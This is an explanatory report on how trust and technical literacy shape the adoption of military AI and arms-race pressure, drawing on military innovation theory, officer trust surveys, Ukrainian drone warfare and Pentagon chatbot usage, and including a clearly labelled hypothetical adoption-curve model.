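# How Trust and Technical Literacy Shape Military AI Adoption and Arms Races

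## What do adoption, trust and an arms race mean in the case of military AI?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise take human perception or judgment, such as recognizing a tank in drone footage or summarizing intercepted messages. Armed forces now use it in offices, in headquarters and on the front line, some far more than others. Money and engineering talent explain part of that difference. Another part may come from how far soldiers, commanders and citizens trust the software and how well they understand it. Whether trust and understanding speed up or slow down the adoption of military AI matters beyond any single army, because rival states watch one another, and a state that expects to fall behind may field systems that it has not properly tested.

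### Inventing, buying and adopting

A force has adopted a technology when its units use it regularly and have the training, organization and doctrine (the agreed way of fighting) to do so. Adoption takes more than inventing or buying the technology, and it comes later.

A military can buy a lot of technology that it never adopts. In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, Plummer (2025), a former US Army officer and defense official, recalls American radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field, and targeting systems too complex to deploy at scale. Plummer fears the same will happen with AI. Even a successful purchase may be small relative to the force it enters. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank,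 based on dozens of interviews, reports that Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones in 2024 with a purchase of 10,000. That was about half of one percent of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, gives a rougher but more recent measure of adoption. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that some 3 million military and civilian workers had access to the two chatbots through it by the start of September 2026. Three weeks later James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. So perhaps one in six workers with access uses it regularly. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, also quotes Mazol as saying that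 roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. These counts are uncertain, and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a higher figure from the same month. Frequent use also doesn't mean that the military has reorganized. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same conference as Mazol that the department was still looking at how to fit AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, into its work. Michael Horowitz's adoption capacity theory tries to explain why some militaries get from purchase to regular use and others do not, starting from the money and organizational change that an innovation requires.

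### What militaries use AI for in late 2026

Office chatbots search, draft and summarize. Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* that GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini, added ChatGPT on August 31, 2026, and that ChatGPT was cleared for sensitive but unclassified material. Mazol said the Pentagon would extend such models to its secret and top secret networks.

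In intelligence analysis, software sorts more material than analysts could read. The Ukrainian platform Griselda, for example, transcribes and analyzes intercepted Russian communications, and its founder says it replaces 99 percent of the human work. Targeting-support software is used closer to a strike, assembling data on possible targets for a commander. The US Maven Smart System does this and has over 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Both kinds of software are decision-support systems, which sort data or recommend actions and leave the decision to a human.

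Partially autonomous drones are the most common case of military AI at the front in Ukraine. A pilot flies the drone by hand, and a neural network recognizes the target and steers the last stretch (Valle, 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, "Jamming forces AI drones into being in Ukraine"). Jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, but a drone that can guide itself at the end no longer needs the link. CSIS found that this self-guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a strike that would take eight or nine drones takes one or two.

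An uncrewed machine is not necessarily autonomous. Ukraine announced in 2026 that it had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* also describes a similar operation in December 2024, in which people steered the robots by remote control.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines it in nearly the same words. In 2025, CSIS found no such weapons in use in Ukraine, but reports from 2026 have superseded that finding. On July 6, a small Russian winged drone flew at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and hit a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the remains of this drone and others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose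 the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of reporting by The New York Times. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) adds that the drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer, which Nvidia does not sell in Russia but which can be bought through resale markets.

The claim comes from one side in the war, and wreckage is better evidence of what a drone could do than of what it did on a given flight. However, Kryzhanivska (2026) also reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* in December that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

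### Trust, and between whom

Trust here means a willingness to depend on a system or an actor, at some risk, in the expectation that it will perform as it should. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), a survey experiment with senior US officers, uses a similar definition, defining trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will reliably perform as expected. This definition excludes judgments of legitimacy. It suits an officer's trust in a machine but suits a voter's less well, because a voter may believe that a weapon works perfectly and still refuse to accept it.

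The same word does duty for at least four relationships:

1. A soldier and a machine. The soldier has to decide whether to act on what the screen shows. Lushenko notes that skeptical servicemembers may step in so often that they cancel out the benefit of the system.
2. The members of a military and their own testers, suppliers and commanders. Few soldiers can inspect a neural network, so they depend on people who tell them that it works, and those people do not agree on what "works" means. Plummer argues that engineers would define trustworthy AI by its resistance to tampering and its results in laboratory tests, operators by whether it is reliable and easy to use in the field, and lawyers and officials by whether someone can explain its output and answer for it.
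3. Citizens and their government. Public trust is the willingness of citizens to accept their government's military use of AI.
4. A state and its rival. Each has to judge whether the other will keep its promises, and whether it can keep its own machines under control.

Organizational trust, the trust inside a military, includes the soldier's relationship with the machine as well as relationships with testers, suppliers and commanders.

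Distrust can slow or speed up the adoption of military AI, depending on which of these relationships it affects. A soldier who distrusts a drone leaves it unused, but distrust of a rival leads a government to order more drones. Two people can therefore disagree about whether "distrust" feeds an arms race while meaning different things by the word.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2023) also distinguish trust from confidence, a distinction they borrow from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In this narrower sense, trust is an active choice to rely on a particular actor, often because of knowledge or shared experience. Confidence does not require a choice. People expect others to behave in a certain way because laws, social norms or established benchmarks make it likely. With AI, confidence would be faith in the programmers,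 the testers and the whole evaluation process, and a person can have it without understanding the algorithm. A pilot who has flown fifty missions with the same guidance module trusts it, while a recruit using it for the first time has confidence in it because the army has certified it.

Everyday English uses "trust" for both trust and confidence, but trust comes from experience with a system, while confidence depends on institutions. Experience builds trust unevenly because, as Horowitz and Kahn point out, people who know a system well also know its limits. A scandal at a test center could destroy soldiers' confidence in a system they had never seen fail. CSIS reports that Ukrainian soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in thirty minutes to a day, and an army that trains people so quickly must be relying mostly on confidence.

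More trust is not always better, as anyone who drives with a navigation app knows. Suppose that the app finds the quicker route nine times in ten. One driver follows it past a warning sign and onto a closed road. This is automation bias, which Horowitz and Kahn define as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability warrants. Another driver, whom the app once sent down a muddy lane, has ignored it ever since. This is algorithm aversion, the habit of discarding an algorithm's advice although the evidence favors using it. A driver with calibrated trust follows the app on most days and looks hard at the road near construction sites, so that reliance matches reliability. (Lushenko lists "calibrated trust" among several names for trust that rests on expected performance, which is a looser use, because trust of that kind can still be too high or too low.)

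Whether people get this balance right may depend on their technical literacy, meaning their knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI. Adoption figures don't show whether they get it right, because the Pentagon's 1.7 million chatbot users may include some who check every answer and others who check none.

### Arms race, racing pressure, security dilemma

An arms race is a contest in which rival states build up or improve their weapons in response to one another. Two neighbors that both buy more drones simply because drones have become cheap are not in an arms race. In the war in Ukraine, the two sides are clearly responding to each other. When one side jams a drone's radio link, the other moves the guidance on board. It is harder to tell who leads than it was with battleships, which intelligence services could count, because much of the value of an AI-guided drone lies in software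 that its makers can update quickly. CSIS notes that Ukrainian firms encrypt this software because an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks.

Racing pressure is the push to field a technology sooner because a rival may field it first. It can affect the side that is ahead as well as the side that is behind. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting altogether.

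The security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950, describes how pressure to race can build even between states that don't want to fight. When one state takes steps to protect itself, its neighbors feel less safe and arm in turn, and no one ends up more secure. Drone guidance is a good example, because a module that helps a drone defend a trench despite jamming can also guide it across a border. The dilemma depends on uncertainty about intentions, though. If a state does plan to attack, its neighbor is right to be afraid, and reassurance would be a mistake.

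### How trust might reach as far as a treaty

Put these terms together and they form a chain, which partly loops back on itself:

1. Trust affects the speed of adoption, because soldiers use what they trust and governments hesitate to field what voters reject.
2. Speed affects rivals' fears. A government that sees AI spreading through an opposing force may expect to lose ground.
3. Fear affects testing and evaluation, the trials that establish whether a system works, and is safe, before and after a force fields it. Trials take time, and a frightened government may not want to spend it.
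4. Accidents, which poorly tested systems should have more often, affect trust among soldiers, voters and perhaps foreign governments too.
5. All of it affects the chance of agreement. That might be a binding treaty, or a confidence-building measure: a voluntary step, such as notification or a hotline, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons.

Any of these links could fail. A rival may not notice how fast its opponent is moving, and a government in a hurry may find ways to test faster instead of testing less. There is also little agreement to explain so far. In October 2026 no treaty covered weapons like the Zaporizhzhia drone, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026), published ahead of a meeting of 128 countries in Geneva. The November talks ended with an agreement to hold more talks. According to CNA's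 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the text and left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Both states may have had reasons for their opposition that were unrelated to trust.

There are two opposed hypotheses about how distrust affects an arms race. In the first, distrust slows adoption because soldiers leave systems unused, testers hold them back and voters object. Rivals then have less to fear and less reason to hurry, which leaves everyone more time for trials. This works only if rivals see the slower pace and believe it is real.

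The other hypothesis is that distrust leaves some states behind, and fear of falling behind makes them rush. Plummer raises this fear about the United States, warning that if US troops do not trust the AI they receive, adversaries who accept more risk will seize the initiative. Plummer recommends more testing, in the field and by the people who will use the systems. A government under heavier pressure might respond to the same warning by skipping tests.

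The effect of distrust on an arms race depends largely on whether both sides share it. If soldiers and voters in both states are equally wary of military AI, both states slow down and neither falls behind, as the brake hypothesis predicts. If only one side is wary, that state falls behind and must either accept the gap or rush to close it. The informative cases are therefore those in which a government learns that its own forces distrust their AI while a rival's forces are using theirs.

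Trust may also matter little in either direction. CSIS describes replacing soldiers with machines as an existential necessity for Ukraine, which faces a much larger army, and jamming would push Ukraine's engineers toward onboard guidance whatever its soldiers thought of AI.

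## What does the theory of military innovation predict about who adopts AI first?

Political scientists have a theory of why some armed forces adopt new ways of fighting sooner than others, and trust plays almost no part in it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argued that a state needs two things to adopt a military innovation: the money to buy or build the technology, and an organization that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit it. Rich states usually have the money, but they often struggle to reorganize because large bureaucracies are hard to change. This gives smaller, more adaptable rivals an opening.

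### What an innovation costs and what it disrupts

Horowitz's theory covers major military innovations, meaning large changes in how leading militaries fight. Blitzkrieg, for example, was Germany's innovation in combining tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, technologies the French and British also had. Germany used it to beat France in 1940.

Once a state has shown what an innovation can do, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima, other states have to respond. A state can try to adopt the innovation or build something to counter it. It can also respond through diplomacy, by allying against the innovator, siding with it or staying neutral.

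How far and how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its financial intensity and the organizational capital it requires. Financial intensity is mostly the cost per unit, which is lower when civilians also buy the technology. Organizational capital is a military's ability to change how it works. A state succeeds in adopting an innovation when it has more money and organizational capital than the innovation requires.

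Organizational capital is harder to measure than money. According to a *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies, Horowitz estimated it from three indicators. The first is how broadly a force defines its mission, which Horowitz judged from internal documents. The US Marines define theirs more broadly than the US Army does, so the Marines should find change easier. The second is the share of its budget a force spends on experiments. The third is the organization's age, which Horowitz counted from the last regime change or the last major war the state lost, on the view that older organizations grow rigid. Horowitz estimated how much organizational capital an innovation requires from how much its first adopter had.

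Combining the two demands gives four cases, and the book has a historical example for three of them:

| Demands of the innovation | Example | Speed of spread | First mover's lead | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cost, high organizational change | Aircraft carriers | Slow, with few adopters | Long | Rich states that can also reorganize |
| High cost, low organizational change | Nuclear weapons | Slow until costs fall | Shorter | Existing major powers |
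| Low cost, high organizational change | Suicide terrorism | Slow among established groups | Long | Newer, more flexible actors |
| Low cost, low organizational change | None in the book | Fast | Short | Followers, at the leader's expense |

Battleships, the book's other case, fall in the middle on both demands.

### Carriers and dreadnoughts

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it saw carriers as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* notes that the three navies had similar technology, and attributes Britain's loss of its lead to command structure and doctrine.

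A military can trust a technology and still adopt it badly. Britain's admirals evidently trusted aircraft enough to depend on them for spotting, but they lacked a reason to reorganize the fleet around them.

Carrier warfare spread slowly afterwards. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt it and failed. Most naval powers invested in submarines and anti-ship missiles instead, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Falling behind in AI may likewise not make a state rush. If it cannot match a rival's drones, it may spend its money on jammers.

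The Yale reviewer objects that Horowitz defines carrier adoption so strictly that France, which operates the carrier *Charles de Gaulle*, counts as a failure. Treating adoption as yes-or-no also ignores quantity. The same problem arises with AI, where a force can have half a million regular chatbot users without changing how it fights.

Battleships spread differently. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, carried only big guns, moved faster than earlier battleships and could hit targets at much longer range. The Hoover Institution estimates that each new ship was worth at least two of the old in gunnery. But Britain owned more of the old ships than anyone, and Sandhaus explains in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new design made all earlier battleships obsolete, which wiped out Britain's advantage and gave Germany a chance to catch up. By 1908 the two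 countries were in a costly building race.

The theory accounts for this fairly well. Dreadnoughts were too expensive for poor states, but a rich navy that already ran battleships could use them without fundamentally changing its organization. Germany also had no large, outdated fleet to convert or abandon, so it gained on Britain after initially lagging behind.

### Railway or stealth bomber?

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies the theory to AI. It treats AI as an enabler, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon, and describes two ways AI might spread.

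If the AI that militaries need is close to what companies sell, it should spread quickly, as railways did in the nineteenth century. Merchants wanted fast shipping, so dense rail networks spread around the world and no army could keep a lasting advantage from them. Training a complex model takes a lot of computing power, but running a finished one takes far less, and software is easy to copy. First movers would then have short leads, and the gaps between the United States and China and between other states could narrow. Armies with equally good systems might compete on numbers.

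If military AI turns out to be hard to derive from civilian products, it should spread more like stealth technology, which few states have managed to copy. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed has no obvious civilian counterpart. Image recognition has one, but even it needs protection in wartime against jamming and deception. The leading powers would then widen their lead over other states, although one of them could still lose ground to another by organizing badly.

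Much of what has happened since fits the railway scenario. The Pentagon's chatbots are versions of commercial ones, and the Zaporizhzhia drone ran on a commercial minicomputer. But the second scenario may still hold for software that commands whole formations.

The organizational demands of AI also vary by use. Horowitz describes Project Maven, the US effort to have algorithms sort drone video, as easy to adopt because it threatens nobody's status. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, might have competed with the pilots who lead naval aviation. The US Navy declined to fund an armed successor and bought a refueling drone that supports crewed jets. So a military can adopt one kind of AI quickly and another slowly, and its average speed may not be a useful measure.

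Horowitz expects a security dilemma whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, states fear that a rival's lead will last, and if it spreads quickly, they feel they must hurry to keep up. Because rivals cannot easily observe each other's progress, they will tend to assume the worst.

### Invention matters less than spread

Some scholars doubt that a technology with commercial origins narrows the gap between militaries. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, studied electricity, a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and needs changes in other technologies before it brings large benefits. They argue that such technologies transform militaries broadly but late, and favor forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Buying a dynamo is easy, but electrifying an army takes thousands of people who understand electricity,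 most of whom work outside the military. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid a sergeant trained as an electrician roughly $40 a month, while civilian jobs paid about $100 for the same skills.

The main comparison is between Britain and Russia. The Russian military worked hard at electrification, training scientists and subsidizing companies, and had some successes, such as its electric mines. But it had no strong electrical industry to support it. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, Russian forces lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt their radio messages, so the Germans could read detailed marching orders. The Germans took 100,000 Russian prisoners.

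Russia was poorer than Britain overall, so its industry might not be the real cause of the electrical gap. Ding and Dafoe therefore also compared submarines, which were just as new but had few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines. It entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, and one Russian class sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, compared with 15 for British submarines in that sea. If poverty or conservative officers explained the electrical gap, the submarine gap should have been as wide.

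The test is clever, but it rests on one technology and two countries, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. Their timeline for AI looks less secure. They suggest that if AI follows electricity's schedule, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. But the Pentagon's use of generative AI grew several times over in under two years. Regular use doesn't mean AI has transformed the military, but electricity did not spread through any military that fast.

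Ding extended the argument to whole economies in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, claiming that economic leadership passes to the states that spread a general-purpose technology most widely, even if other states invented it. In Ding's account, education that gives many ordinary engineers the relevant skills helps states do this. A reviewer in a 2025 *Asia Policy* roundtable called the answer "provocative albeit unsatisfying". For military AI, the argument implies that technical literacy matters more than leading laboratories, because an army needs many people who can adapt a model to their unit's work.

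### Where trust and literacy fit

Technical literacy fits within organizational capital. The Yale reviewer criticizes Horowitz's indicators for leaving out workforce education, and management scholars have long used a similar concept, absorptive capacity, which is an organization's ability to recognize, take in and apply outside knowledge. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a study of AI in companies, uses absorptive capacity to explain why firms with access to the same models get different results. Tannenberg is a military example of this.

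Trust fits the theory less well. Organizational capital belongs to a whole force and should help it adopt any innovation, while trust applies to a particular system. A unit that has money and loves to experiment might still refuse to use a target-recognition program that mistook a tractor for a tank last month. Trust therefore looks like a third condition, alongside money and organizational capital. Horowitz came close to saying so in 2018, when he wrote that whether a technology works in predictable and explainable ways influences how much senior leaders trust it and whether they use it.

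A dispute over Horowitz's statistics shows why it helps to treat trust separately. Horowitz studied 233 terrorist groups and found that more recently founded ones were more likely to adopt suicide bombing, which fits the idea that old organizations are rigid. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, replied that groups which never adopted the tactic may not have wanted it. They also found his measure of age odd, because he subtracted a group's founding year from 2006, so a group that existed only in 1983 counted as 23 years old. In addition, 18 of the 41 adopters had formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the tactic was already prominent. After Gilli and Gilli added a measure of each group's incentive, the age effect was not statistically significant in seven of nine models. They accept that organizational obstacles hold back other innovations,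 including drone warfare.

The same confusion could easily arise with AI. A brigade may leave its software unused because it is unable to use it or because it is unwilling to, perhaps out of distrust. A researcher who attributes every unused system to a lack of capacity will miss the cases caused by distrust.

Militaries can also be unwilling to adopt a technology for reasons other than distrust. The US Navy could have begun adopting radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Presumably they did not doubt that it could carry a message. An officer who resists AI today because it will make their job less important may say instead that it is unreliable, and a survey would record that as distrust.

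Trust may also be a result of adoption. The sociologist Everett Rogers divided adoption into knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation, and *The Deployment Wall* notes that most failures come in the last two stages, after the organization has decided to adopt. If soldiers learn to trust a system only by using it, high trust in fast-adopting armies is weak evidence that trust sped up adoption. Measuring trust before a system arrives would help to settle the question. If that early trust predicts how much soldiers use the system later, trust is at least partly a cause.

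It is probably both. Small early differences could then grow, because a force that fields a system early gains experience, trusts it more and uses it more. An early accident could instead reduce trust and use. Trust should matter most where people can decline to use a system, as when an officer can ignore a recommendation on a screen, and much less where the software runs inside a munition and nobody on the front line has a choice.

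### Explanations that leave trust out

The simplest alternative explanation is threat. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies, and South Korea gave up its nuclear program after the United States extended its protection. A state that is frightened enough may adopt AI whatever its soldiers think of it, as Ukraine's case suggests. Horowitz replies that threat may predict who tries to adopt an innovation but not who succeeds. Threat is also hard to measure independently, because the best sign that a state feels threatened is often that it is buying weapons.

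Industry and infrastructure could matter more than fear or trust. Gilli and Gilli's theory, the ecosystem challenge, divides the problem into making a technology and then supporting it with organization and infrastructure. In *Diffusion Requirements of Military AI*, Bayer (2023) prefers this theory to Horowitz's for AI, arguing that Horowitz's financial factor assumes spending is enough to produce innovation. Infrastructure limited AI use at the Pentagon in September 2026, when even an analyst who completely trusted the department's chatbots had to wait for it to extend them to its secret networks before using them on secret material.

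Scholars have variously attributed military innovation to domestic factors such as civilian leaders who force change on generals, rivalry between services for money, struggles between old and new branches within a service, and military culture. Voters and norms can also discourage a state from adopting a weapon, as the usual explanations of Japan's decision not to build nuclear weapons suggest.

Horowitz also suggests that democracies may want AI because it puts fewer of their soldiers at risk, while autocracies may want it because they do not trust their own people and software lets them rely on fewer of them. In that case, distrust speeds up adoption because it is directed at the people the software would replace.

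These explanations are hard to tell apart by comparing countries, because countries differ in all of these factors at once. Comparing units within one army is more promising, because they face a similar threat, buy from the same industry and answer to the same government. If some units still use the same system more than others, trust and literacy become more likely explanations.

### An illustration: what a trust gap could cost

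The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the share of units using an AI system follows a logistic curve, the standard mathematical form of the S-curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here p is the share of units using the system in year t, m is the year in which the share reaches half, and r sets the speed of adoption. The odds of use, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of e^r every year. Going from 5 percent to 50 percent use raises the odds from 1/19 to 1, which takes ln(19)/r years, or about 2.94/r.

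Suppose two rivals have the same money and technology, and both start with AI in 5 percent of their units. State A's soldiers trust the system more than State B's do, so r, the growth rate of adoption, is 0.6 in State A and 0.4 in State B. AI reaches half of State A's units in 4.9 years and half of State B's in 7.4.

| Years since both were at 5% | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 15% |
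| 5 | 51% | 28% |
| 7 | 78% | 46% |
| 10 | 96% | 74% |
| 15 | Nearly 100% | 96% |

B has the system in half of its units two and a half years after A does. That is a long time in a war, roughly the time between Ukraine's first purchase of AI-enhanced drones and the Zaporizhzhia attack. The gap in adoption is widest after about seven years, at just over 30 percentage points, and then closes by itself. B therefore has the most reason to fear A's lead in the middle of the process. B could make up for its wariness by starting earlier. If 12 percent of its units already used the system when A had 5 percent, B would reach half at the same time as A.

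Nobody has measured r for a military, or shown that trust could change it by a third. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that AI use was concentrated in a small minority of US companies, which fits the early part of an S-curve. But that part of the curve looks much the same whatever comes later, so these data are little help in predicting where it will level off.

That gap is serious because distrust might lower the ceiling on adoption instead of slowing it. If B's r is also 0.6 but 45 percent of its units will never use the system, B takes 7.7 years to reach half of all its units, almost the same delay as before, and never exceeds 55 percent. The two kinds of distrust would look alike for years but call for different remedies, because slow learners only need time, while people who object on principle may never change their minds.

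The curve also counts a unit that uses AI badly the same as one that uses it well. A's soldiers may be adopting quickly because they trust the system more than they should.

Finally, the example assumes that each state ignores the other. If B instead notices the gap in year 3, when it is only nine points, and raises its r to 0.6 from then on, it reaches half its units after 5.9 years, one year behind A. The formula does not distinguish between a rate that rises because of better training and one that rises because B skips trials.

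## Do soldiers and officers trust AI, and does distrust slow its use?

Researchers have surveyed officers about what makes them trust an AI system, and in a few American cases a commander or unit declined to use a system they had doubts about. The surveys measure attitudes fairly well but don't measure behavior, and the refusals usually have other possible explanations besides distrust.

### An experiment with senior officers

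In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers studying there and at the Naval War College. The US military draws its generals and admirals from these colleges' students. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions with randomly combined features.

Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an adversary of similar strength. The descriptions varied nine features of the technology:

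- whether it worked on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- how much control humans kept
- how many civilians died
- how many friendly soldiers it saved
- how much it helped the mission
- who regulated it
- which other country had it

The officers read nine descriptions of systems and rated their trust in each from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). One might be a precise intelligence system on the ground, controlled jointly by humans and machines, that France also uses. Another might be an unregulated, fully autonomous strike system that China also has.

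The computer mixes the features at random, so when a researcher compares all the highly precise systems with all the less precise ones, the other differences average out and the effect of precision remains. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which a difference of 0.25 equals one step of the original scale.

Lushenko reports in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* that the survey produced nearly 100 usable responses and over 800 ratings. That is a lot for such senior officers, but they are a convenience sample and do not represent the whole military.

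Civilian deaths affected trust most by a wide margin. Trust was 0.31 lower for systems with the highest death toll than for systems that killed two civilians or fewer, a drop of more than one full step. One officer accepted civilian deaths only if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Helping the mission did little to make up for civilian deaths. A high contribution to the mission raised trust by only 0.05 compared with a medium one, and officers rated a system lower once it killed more than about 20 civilians, however useful it was.

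Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared control. Using a fully autonomous system for strikes lowered trust by 0.12. The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than systems under shared control.

International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, and Lushenko gives this finding some weight. But average trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The officers seem to want somebody to oversee the technology, but the survey can't show that they care much who it is. There was weaker evidence that officers who favored congressional approval of military AI trusted the technology more. Lushenko suggests that such approval may help shield commanders from blame for mistakes. If so, officers'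 trust depends partly on who will answer for a mistake, which a more accurate algorithm would not change.

Officers also didn't trust AI more when an adversary was using it, though Lushenko had expected the pressure of competition to have that effect. Average trust stayed around 0.65 whether the other user was China, Russia, an ally or a partner. One officer saw China's use of a system as a reason to trust it less, because China might also have found a way to counter it.

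This null result counts against the idea that rivalry makes officers less skeptical. It is much weaker evidence on whether rivalry makes them want AI sooner, because Lushenko asked how much officers trusted a system. An officer could want a system sooner because China has it, without trusting it any more. The survey could also have missed a small effect, since the margin of error on each average is about ±0.03 or ±0.04.

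An average of 0.65 is about 3.6 on the original five-point scale, between neutral and trusting. Even the systems with the highest civilian death toll averaged 0.47, just below neutral. So these officers were wary of particular kinds of AI rather than hostile to AI in general.

The experiment also left out one of the main sources of distrust, which is doubt about whether a system is as precise as claimed. The experiment gave officers each system's precision and the number of people it killed. A ship's captain has only a supplier's claim or a test report about a system's precision, and may reject a system that would be trusted if the claim were believed. Lushenko notes other limits, including that a survey can't reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis. The survey is also three years old, and its respondents had seen much less of what language models can do than officers have today.

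### Supporting AI without trusting it

One of Lushenko's respondents, an officer, wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but accepted that AI was a big part of the military's future. This mix of distrust and acceptance may be common. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow found that people training to become officers, like the senior officers, were open to AI that supports human judgment but reluctant to hand decisions over to it.

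A military full of such people could buy AI quickly, because they don't oppose buying it. Their distrust would appear later, in how they use it. They might restrict it to a few tasks or ask someone to confirm every output, and purchasing figures wouldn't show this.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. These cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and they were more willing to work with systems that misidentify targets, particularly when those systems contributed a lot to the mission. Resistance to AI may therefore fall as the cadets move up the ranks, without any effort to reduce it. That would not clearly be an improvement, because the cadets were also more tolerant of errors. The survey cannot separate the effects of age, experience and familiarity with software.

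Troops had doubts about remote systems before AI became the issue. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed the people who call in air strikes for troops on the ground, and reported in 2017 and 2019 that respondents preferred crewed aircraft to drones when those troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings, as the Modern War Institute article notes. The preference depended on how much danger the troops were in, so it wasn't a general dislike of drones. It also can't have been much of a judgment on software, because human pilots flew the drones remotely. Some of soldiers' current reluctance about AI may likewise come from the absence of a person who shares their risk, and better test results would do little to reduce that part of it.

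Miron and colleagues (2025) surveyed senior officers at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College. Lushenko reports that the British officers weighed largely the same factors as the Americans, for both tactical and strategic decisions. Because Britain and the United States train and fight together, this is a weak test of whether the pattern holds across countries. It also provides no evidence about officers in China or Russia, whose trust would matter most in an arms race with the United States.

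### What units do with systems they doubt

Jake Steckler, a researcher and former Army aviation officer, has collected some evidence on behavior. His study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), draws on his own service and on interviews with defense officials, people in the arms industry and Ukrainian soldiers.

The clearest case of distrust slowing AI use comes from the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. In 2024, a warship captain delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using the AI in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training, which left the captain with no basis for trusting the update.

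This is a single story from an interview, and the captain may well have been right, since a ship that expects missile attacks is a bad place to try out new software, with or without AI. Still, the case shows where an individual's trust can matter, because one officer could keep the update off the ship's systems even though the Navy had presumably paid for it and approved it.

The case of the RQ-7 Shadow, a reconnaissance drone that crews fly by remote control, lasted much longer. The Shadow isn't an AI system, but Steckler uses it to show how units treat equipment that their superiors want them to use. Beginning in 2014, the Army paired Shadows with Apache attack helicopters. The drones took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that the Apaches could handle. Working with them also gave already overloaded helicopter crews another task. Units began leaving their Shadows behind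 when they deployed to combat. One company commander explained that they had "more reliable and lethal" ways to watch the enemy.

This distrust did reduce use, but it came from experience and seems to have matched how well the machine did the job. Steckler also quotes a former Shadow operator, Jim Lollar, who saw the drones move from infantry units to aviation units. The infantry valued them as a source of intelligence, but to the aviators they were "just a liability". The aircraft was the same, so the difference must have come from the job and the unit.

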